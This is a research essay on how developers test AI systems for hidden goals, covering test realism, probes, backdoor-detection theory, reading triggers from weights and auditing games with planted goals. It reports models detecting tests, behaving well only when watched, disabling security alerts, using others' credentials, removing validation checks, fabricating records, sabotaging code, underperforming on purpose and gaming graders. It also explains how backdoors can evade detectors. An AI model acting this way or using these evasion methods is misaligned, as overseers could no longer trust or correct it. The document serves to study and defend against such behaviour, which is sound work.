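The most direct way to reduce I is to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and backs them with realistic infrastructure. But Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect. OpenAI adds that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next, so tests have to keep getting more realistic to stop I from rising.

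OpenAI also replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them, so the user's request is genuine. But if the model uses tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the conversation is a test.

In principle, developers could instead make deployment look more like a test. The agent that took shortcuts through lava would be safe if every real bridge had guardrails. This would work only as long as nobody removed the guardrails and the agent had no other way to tell deployment from a test.

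Observing the system in live use removes the difference between test and deployment for the period of observation. It can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In one internal case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled them. But a monitor may miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also hide what would have followed. The number of observations needed is again the number for random sampling, but here any failure affects real people, and the first informative observation of a catastrophic failure would come too late to prevent it.

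OpenAI therefore also uses auditor agents, which are AI systems with a large computing budget. They alter tasks and environments, watch what the model does and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and fabricating replacement records. Such a search can expose many bad goals at a far higher rate than random tests would. If a mimic behaves well whenever it detects signs of testing, the search helps only if the auditor finds a situation without those signs.

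### Testing the training process instead of the model

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025) suggests testing the program that trains a model rather than the finished model. Developers would build many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated inhabitants and a written criterion for failure, such as an AI takeover. They would run the whole training process in each world, release the resulting model there and let the simulation run.

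If the worlds are independent draws from some distribution, 461 worlds without a failure give 99% confidence that the process produces a dangerous model in at most 1% of worlds. The approach addresses mimics in a way that testing one model can't, because the developers can let a simulated takeover succeed. A model that waits for a real opportunity would get one in its own world, and it has no other world to compare it with.

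The guarantee covers new draws from the same distribution, so it applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw. Kalai acknowledges that someone would have to design such a distribution. If real training data contain something that all the synthetic data lack, such as a detailed account of how people test AI systems, the process might produce mimics only in the real run. The tests would also require a lot of computation, since each of the 461 is a complete training run. Developers would probably have to use much smaller models, and would miss any goal that appears only in large ones. If they revised the process after each failure, they would also need new worlds for the next round, for the same reason that a test loses value once training has used it.

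A less resource-intensive way to examine the process is to inspect the training that actually took place. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the evaluation company Apollo Research do this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI with access to training data and intermediate versions of models. Among other things, the team will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Evidence for that claim would make some mimics less probable before any test begins. It would not exclude goals that training never rewarded, such as the one the CoinRun agents acquired.

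## Can tests of a system's internals reduce the number?

No behavioural test that the tester has the resources to run can rule out a mimic hypothesis, but a network with the mimic's goal may still differ internally from one with the intended goal. An internal test could then tell the two apart even if the trigger never appears.

One internal reading can also have many possible results. In the coin game with 1,000 untried levels, behavioural tests rule out exceptions one level at a time. If the network stored the number of the exceptional level in a readable form, a single reading would distinguish between all 1,001 hypotheses.

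However, the tester has to know what to look for inside the network. The hypothesis "Get the coin, except on level 4,817" predicts what the agent will do on every level, but a tester can't check it against the network's internals until somebody works out how a network would represent the exception. Most of the evidence therefore comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, where they can check what they find against the trigger they chose.

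### Counting with an imperfect probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's activations on an input to estimate whether some condition holds, in this case whether the trigger is active. Srivastava analyses a probe whose sensitivity and specificity are known. Sensitivity is the share of triggered inputs on which the probe fires, and specificity is the share of other inputs on which it doesn't. The probe's quality γ is the sum of the two minus one, so γ is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a coin flip.

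A tester who knows these rates can correct for the probe's mistakes. Suppose both are 75%, so that γ = 0.5, and the trigger is active on 10% of inputs. The probe then fires on 30% of all inputs, 7.5% correctly and 22.5% as false alarms. The tester sees only the 30% total, but can subtract the 25% false-alarm rate and divide by γ to get the correct 10%.

Srivastava uses this to estimate a system's average loss in deployment, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an error of at most r with failure probability η, the stated bound is

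(18 / (γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

samples from deployment, and as many from the evaluation. For γ = 0.5, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, that is about 158,000 of each. Unlike the bounds for behavioural tests, this one doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in the evaluation.

The bound is less useful than it looks. It requires samples from deployment, which a tester usually doesn't have before release. If the tester can also observe the loss on each of those samples, a plain average is accurate to within 0.05 after only 738 samples, by a standard inequality. Srivastava's correction for the losses also doesn't account for how often the probe fires. Suppose the system in the example fails on every triggered input and on no others, so its average loss is 0.10. If the trigger is equally common in both sets of samples, the corrected estimate approaches −0.03 as the number of samples grows, so the 158,000 figure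 doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

The correction for the trigger's frequency is sound and does not require a record of what went wrong. At the same settings, about 3,000 deployment readings are enough to estimate that frequency to within five percentage points.

For rare triggers, a probe is more useful as a filter. Suppose it fires on every triggered input and on one in 1,000 of the others. If one input in a million is triggered, there are about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. A reviewer can then examine about 1,000 inputs closely instead of a million, but the million must still include a triggered input.

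### How does anyone know a probe's quality?

To measure a probe's sensitivity, researchers need inputs on which they know the condition holds. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception because they can't yet confidently label enough cases as deceptive or honest. The proposed workarounds also seem insufficient on their own.

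When researchers plant a trigger, labels are available, and probes do very well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes for sleeper agents, which are models that researchers trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. The probes scored above 99% at detecting that a model was about to misbehave, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Some did so even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger.

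A probe for the wrong concept can miss a trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an eight-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's developers planted the phrase during its initial training. Probes for language classified the triggered text as English throughout the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. A tester who had measured such a probe on ordinary English and French text could have assigned it a γ that was far too high for this trigger.

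Detecting a trigger also doesn't explain what it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies similar language-switching triggers and finds internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but don't necessarily control the switch.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not have to decide in advance whether a network has a trigger. Recognising the trigger when it arrives can be enough, if there is still time to block the action. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about functions with yes/no outputs:

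1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, by drawing one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

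The defender sees a complete description of the function and can also run it on random inputs.

The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose F contains one function for each level of the coin game, and each function makes an exception only on its own level. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f with its exception on x* and an f* with its exception on another random level. The defender would then always see a function and an input unrelated to its exception, and could only guess. If the attacker has to choose f first, f almost always behaves normally on x*. The only f* that differs from f on x* is then the one with its exception there, so the defender just has to check whether the function makes an exception on the input it came with.

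For other classes, the answer depends on the VC dimension of F (the most inputs on which its functions give every combination of answers). Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The chance approaches 1 exactly when ε = o(1/VC(F)), meaning that ε becomes vanishingly small compared with 1/VC(F).

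To win, the defender trains a new function on a random sample of the suspect function's outputs and checks whether the two functions agree on the given input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function resembles f even if the suspect function is f*. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

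A rarer trigger doesn't make this defence harder. If ε falls to one in a billion, samples of 200,000 still give the defender at least the same chance of winning, while a tester who waits for the trigger to come up in random tests needs a thousand times as many tests as before. The defender is better off because someone else supplies the input.

This defence uses only the function's outputs. The general version takes exponential time, but the defence is fast for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its paper. Each vote therefore amounts to training a new network.

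### A defence that runs no tests

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that uses the function's internal structure and needs no sample. It works for decision trees, which check one bit of the input at a time until they reach an answer. The defender counts the checks the tree makes on the given input and raises the alarm if there are too many.

Suppose that all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the trigger's path has j questions in f and k in f*, then f and f* also give different outputs on every input with the same answers to all of those questions. Those inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total, so j + k must be at least 40. Each leaf of f that is 20 or more questions deep receives at most 2⁻²⁰ of inputs, so all such leaves together receive less than 0.1%. The trigger's j is therefore almost certainly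 below 20, in which case k must be above 20. A defender who follows the input's single path through the tree and raises the alarm at 20 questions is right more than 99.9% of the time.

The corresponding check can fail for other kinds of function. In a logical formula, the check would look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. The researcher Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a much simpler one on only one input, the trigger. When the formula's inputs are random, each of its gates receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time, so no single gate looks unusual at the trigger.

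Christiano and colleagues proved that, if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits in general. These are circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and according to ARC they are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. The original function and the backdoored one differ only on the trigger, yet a defender who has the whole circuit and the trigger does only negligibly better than guessing. The defender can see the output, but the original function's outputs look random, so the defender can't tell which output would be right. In practice, a defender might recognise a disastrous action without knowing what the original function would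 have done.

Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed this for some simple networks, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) showed it for a large class of deep networks.

### Triggers that enter through training labels

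In those constructions, the attacker controls something besides the training labels, such as the weights or the randomness used in training. Kaneko (2026) replies in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who controls only the labels can't achieve the same secrecy.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. They label 10,000 examples by this rule, pair the triggered ones with a bad response and train a model on all of them. If the attack works, the model gives the bad response to new triggered inputs and not to others, so it has learned the rule from 10,000 labelled examples. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't efficiently train it into a model through labels.

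Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

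The hard rule shows that the number of examples isn't always the obstacle. Its secret weights have 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings. By the formula for random tests, about 2,300 labelled examples contain enough information to rule out, with 99% confidence, every setting that is wrong on at least 5% of inputs. The attacker's models were trained on far more examples and classified 82% to 87% of them correctly, but only by memorising them.

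The reply assumes that the defender can inspect the whole model, knows the training procedure and has the resources to run it. It also assumes that the trigger rule affected the model only through labels, not through the weights, the randomness of training or the choice of inputs. Most importantly, the defender must already have labelled examples, including triggered ones, from the distribution the attacker used. Somebody with thousands of triggered examples already knows that the system misbehaves. The result therefore helps with identification after a system has failed verification, but not with verification itself.

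Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the triggers. The model had between one and ten secret strings and misbehaved only when all of them appeared in the input. The defender used an existing search method to generate likely triggers and took the labels from the model's own responses. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the attacker's labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

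Triggers defined by meaning may be harder to find. One scanner lets a suspect model write freely, because the model may reproduce memorised examples from the attacker's data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies this idea to a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the model's 512 texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

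### Reading a trigger from the weights

A tester who can read the trigger from the weights doesn't have to wait for it to turn up in a test. Khilar did this for small language models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026). Khilar fine-tuned the models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored ones agreed with the user only when the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", appeared in training with correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by detecting that some phrase was special.

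The method never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's to isolate the changes that fine-tuning made, then calculates how strongly those changes affect how the early layers process each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning changes the processing of some tokens a lot whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score across about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and reports the token that stands out most.

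The reported token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model. Khilar had fixed the method before creating these triggers. One of the two models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so a single reading narrows 49,152 candidates to one. That model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. A tester who knows that "ledger" is part of the phrase still has to find the rest, but can start with the obvious combinations.

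The method also withstood some attempts to evade it, but not others. When Khilar left the first six layers unchanged while planting the backdoor, the method still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. It found none in any of the 16 models where the backdoor was in deeper layers and the unused early layers contained noise or changes copied from a clean model. An attacker who knew the scoring formula could also add it to the training objective as a penalty. The method then failed for both triggers and at every penalty strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time.

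The readings identify a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that the method reads were reset to their original values. In another model, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. A reading can therefore suggest a phrase to test, but a behavioural test has to confirm that the phrase has any effect.

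None of these models had more than half a billion parameters, and they all learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored a perfect 1 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5). It is therefore unclear whether the method would work on a frontier model.

### Do results on planted triggers apply to unplanned goals?

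Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a system that behaves well only while it detects signs of training. In their view, the analogy is flawed because a backdoor's trigger is random. If ordinary training produces such a system, the trigger depends on how the system reasons about its situation, and nothing makes that random. Every new copy could then end up with the same trigger, so their defence, which is to train new copies and take a vote, may fail for the same reason as Kosoy's population of networks.

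Kaneko's argument doesn't cover this case either. When a goal arises unplanned, nobody has labelled any triggered examples, and the training data may contain only good behaviour. The trigger comes from how the network generalises beyond its data, as happened when the CoinRun agents learned to run to the wall.

Khilar's method could also miss an unplanned goal because it looks for what distinguishes the suspect from clean models with the same base. If ordinary training tends to produce the goal, the supposedly clean models may have it too, and the comparison would not reveal it. The trigger may also be a kind of situation, such as when nobody is watching, rather than a particular word.

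Planted goals may be unusually easy to read as well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking. Its method compares each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of random, unrelated text. The difference alone often indicated the subject of the training, and an AI agent with these readings identified the planted objectives far better than one that could only chat with the models. But mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Ordinary training data are varied, so a goal that arises from them may leave a much fainter trace.

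Unplanned goals may be easier to detect than planted ones in two respects. First, developers can keep a record of the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger, and ARC suggests that a record of training might help in a similar way, even if the network is hard to interpret. Second, Christiano and colleagues expect defences based on a network's internal mechanism to carry over to unplanned goals better than those based on retraining. A test that recognised the computation a system uses to infer that it is being trained would work whether or not somebody had planted that computation. So far, their main example of such a defence is the one for decision trees.

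When a goal is unplanned, there is also no attacker adjusting the weights to defeat a particular test. But developers could create the same pressure if they penalised a network during training whenever an internal test flagged it. In Khilar's experiment, such a penalty defeated the internal test and left the backdoor intact, so developers have the same reason to keep internal tests out of training as they have for behavioural tests.

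## What have audits of models with planted goals found?

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and auditors try to identify it. Because the first team knows the goal, it can measure how often auditors find it.

### Four teams and one hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

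Only one team lost, so the result could reflect a difference in skill rather than access. But tests of individual methods also suggest that access matters. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly worked 0% of the time under realistic conditions, whereas sparse autoencoders could recover the goal. (A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into features that people can often label.) All four teams investigated the same model, which did have a hidden goal, so the game didn't measure false alarms.

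### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditors knew. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, at three sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to have a *secret loyalty* to a particular politician. The models were trained to encourage violence or sabotage when a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit that politician. Each model did this in about 70% of new conversations with such users, and at most 2.5% of the time when the user had no extreme views or supported somebody else.

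The auditors used five behavioural methods. They asked the model directly, wrote the start of its reply, wrote the start of a "hidden scratchpad" for it, dropped the chat format, or let it write the user's messages as well as its own. They ran ten prompts per method, three times each, for 150 completions per model at each level of knowledge. The table pools results from three models at a time, so every count is out of 450. The "diluted" models have seven billion parameters, and loyalty examples made up only 3% to 12.5% of their training data.

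| What the auditor knew | Loyal models | Diluted loyal models | Models without the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The above and the trigger, but not the politician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The above and the politician, but not the trigger | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Both the trigger and the politician | 52 | 10 | 0 |

Describing the trigger didn't help without the politician's name, probably because a conversation can't contain the whole trigger unless it involves the right politician. With the name alone, about one completion in 21 revealed the loyalty. At that rate, 63 independent completions would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the diluted models it would take about 670, even though they misbehaved nearly as often given the full trigger (56% to 65% of the time).

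These counts exclude false alarms. A language model first judged each completion, and reading the ones it flagged showed that about a third did not reveal the loyalty. Models often invent a secret objective when someone presses them to state one.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that audits a model through longer conversations, and ran it 20 times on each model at each level. Petri never triggered the loyalty at the first three levels. With full knowledge, it triggered the loyalty in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 audits for the three model sizes. But a version of the smallest model without the loyalty also gave loyal-looking replies in 14 of 20 audits, so the raw counts mean little unless they are compared with results from models that lack the loyalty.

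A better comparison keeps the model the same and changes the politician. When the auditors of the seven-billion-parameter model knew everything, 18% of 50 completions showed loyalty to the correct politician, compared with 4% to 8% for four others. If the true rates are 18% and 6%, the formula for sequential tests implies that ruling out one wrong politician takes about 74 completions at δ = 0.01. Testing a list of a hundred politicians would then take about 7,400 completions, or about 370,000 if the auditor also has to try 50 possible triggers for each one.

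This count grows in proportion to the number of candidates, as in the coin game, because a conversation about one politician reveals very little about loyalty to another. A tip that names the politician would divide the count by a hundred. Lamerton and Roger consider it impractical to search every combination even for a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the most likely candidates.

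The auditors could miss a trigger that wasn't especially narrow. Lamerton and Roger trained one more model without any examples of refusing in similar situations. It misbehaved in 19% of conversations with extreme supporters of other politicians, and in 39% of conversations with extreme opponents of its own politician. The auditors still found nothing at the first three levels.

Access to the training data made much more difference. A language model read 100 random training conversations from each diluted dataset and rated how concerning they were. In the three datasets, 5 of the 7, 3 of the 5 and 1 of the 3 conversations with the top rating were loyalty examples. Even when such examples make up 3.125% of the data, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. At that dilution, the exposure rate p is about 3% for somebody reading the data, but it was too low to measure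 for somebody questioning the model. However, an attacker might be able to disguise the examples, and an unplanned goal may have no such examples in the data.

### Behavioural and internal tools on the same models

*AuditBench* is a collection of 56 versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, so each behaviour has four models. The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one additional tool. In each run it wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

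The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Someone given the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and include the right one 71% of the time without talking to the model. Four yes/no tests could distinguish all 14 if each split the remaining behaviours evenly. The agent mainly struggled to think of the right hypothesis. For example, when one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

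The best tools were behavioural. In the most successful, a second AI system wrote up to 100 varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. When the agent had to write its own openings one at a time, the success rate was no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of those runs, the agent never used the tool.

Internal tools raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, had a success rate of only 22.3%, partly because the altered model confessed to misconduct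 it had not learned and the agent followed these false leads.

A good tool can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an *activation oracle*, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. If runs are independent and these rates are exact, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 47 runs with chat alone and two with the oracle. The 47 runs also produce 470 guesses to check. A behavioural tool did just as well on this model, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

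Larger batches of prompts made little difference on the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An average like this can combine behaviours the agent nearly always finds with others it nearly always misses, and repeating the audit does little to uncover the second kind. Every run had the same token limit, so the results don't show whether a much longer investigation would have found the missed behaviours. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

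### Tests that don't need the trigger

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 models with known behaviours, then trained a single set of additional weights that makes any of those models describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same weights to a new model that started from the same base. On *AuditBench*, the agent's success rate was 59% with these weights, 44% with the best earlier internal tool and 53% with the best behavioural tool. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58% for their best behavioural tool, so the lead over behavioural testing may be small.

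The adapter is better at revealing a model's behaviours than the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a replica of the model from the four-team game, which Anthropic describes as able to withstand attempts to expose it from its outputs. Asked 100 general questions, the replica described 16 of its 52 known behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never stated the goal that connected these behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models.

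False alarms are a serious problem for this method. A model with the adapter often describes behaviours that it doesn't have but that featured in the adapter's training. In an earlier game run by the UK AI Security Institute, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed. The adapter made two of those models report deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, but other models without that behaviour also reported it in 15.8%.

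In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test one candidate behaviour at a time. They train the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't.

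Kane and colleagues first tested limited training on five models that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review their replies. Ten behavioural attacks, with 100 completions each, could not distinguish these models from clean ones, but limited training distinguished all five. When they trained each model on each of the five behaviours, without clean models for comparison, four models learned their own hidden behaviour most readily. The exception was a model that left tasks unfinished.

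The number of tests grows with the number of candidate behaviours but not with the number of possible triggers. A hundred behaviours and a thousand triggers make 100,000 combinations but require only a hundred sets of examples. Each training run on these small models took about 18 minutes on one processor, so testing 1,000 candidate behaviours would take roughly 300 hours, or twice that with a clean model for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or detects one that isn't there. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms on a list of 1,000.

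The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. With examples on related subjects, the method distinguished seven smaller *AuditBench* models from the model they started from, although Kane and colleagues had selected those seven partly because their behaviour was easy to see. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable weights, the model learned to do this 64% as strongly as with full training. It did not learn at all to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, which an earlier search had never found it doing.

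### Finding saboteurs among clean models

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). It trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, mostly by damaging code, and prepared two without this goal. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher then had two hours to classify the five models.

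The auditor classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% sure that each of the three saboteurs was one, and he put the chance below 50% for each of the two clean models. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. Catching three out of three saboteurs gives 95% confidence only that such an audit catches more than 37% of similar saboteurs.

The agent's summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but the clean models also behaved erratically, so the difference did not show in the averages. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Generating more transcripts would not have helped someone who looked only at the averages.

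These saboteur models were not trained to hide, and sometimes wrote down their intentions. On ordinary coding work unrelated to Anthropic, two of them committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time. The audit could still find examples because it ran many coding tasks and somebody read the worst results. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only makes plausible mistakes to be much harder to catch, because each transcript would look innocent and auditors would have to compare the model's average performance with what it should be able to do.

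An audit can also miss a trigger that is common in ordinary use. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks in which it could cheat to get a high score. The model learned to pursue high scores by almost any means, though nobody had directly given it a hidden goal. In simulations of real hacking incidents, it attacked outside companies to steal an answer key. It appeared aligned when no grader was evident and misbehaviour offered no reward, and the researchers found it very hard to recognise as misaligned from ordinary alignment tests. An alignment audit without graded tasks can't expose this goal, even if the system is given such tasks every day in use. The simulations exposed the model because the researchers knew from earlier incidents which situations to stage.

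### Planted goals and the goals that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, the auditors knew there was something to find, and often what kind of thing it was. The auditors in *Distill to Detect* (2026), for example, knew they were looking for a preference, though not what it was for. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden goal. If only one model in a hundred has one, and an audit detects 60% of these but also flags 10% of the models without one, about 94% of the flagged models have no hidden goal.

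Success also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show a behaviour equally strongly but learned it in different ways, and finds that internal tools vary greatly in how well they reveal it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how easily auditors can find the behaviour. A high success rate may therefore reflect the planting method more than the tool. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. Kane and colleagues report encouraging results on unplanted behaviours, but other researchers had already discovered those behaviours.

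The planted goals also come from a short list that researchers thought of in advance. *AuditBench* has only 14, so a perfect score would show only that the auditor can find those 14 and perhaps others like them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names validation as one of two major challenges for alignment audits, because auditors have no direct way to know whether they have found everything.

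Auditors could use their success rate on planted goals to estimate how many unplanned goals they missed. This assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find, which nobody has shown. Suppose auditors find 60% of the planted goals and three that nobody planted. Under that assumption, there are probably about five unplanned goals, with two still hidden. The estimate fails completely for mimics, because a goal that no available tool can detect adds nothing to the number found. The estimate would be two hidden goals whether there were no such goals or a thousand.
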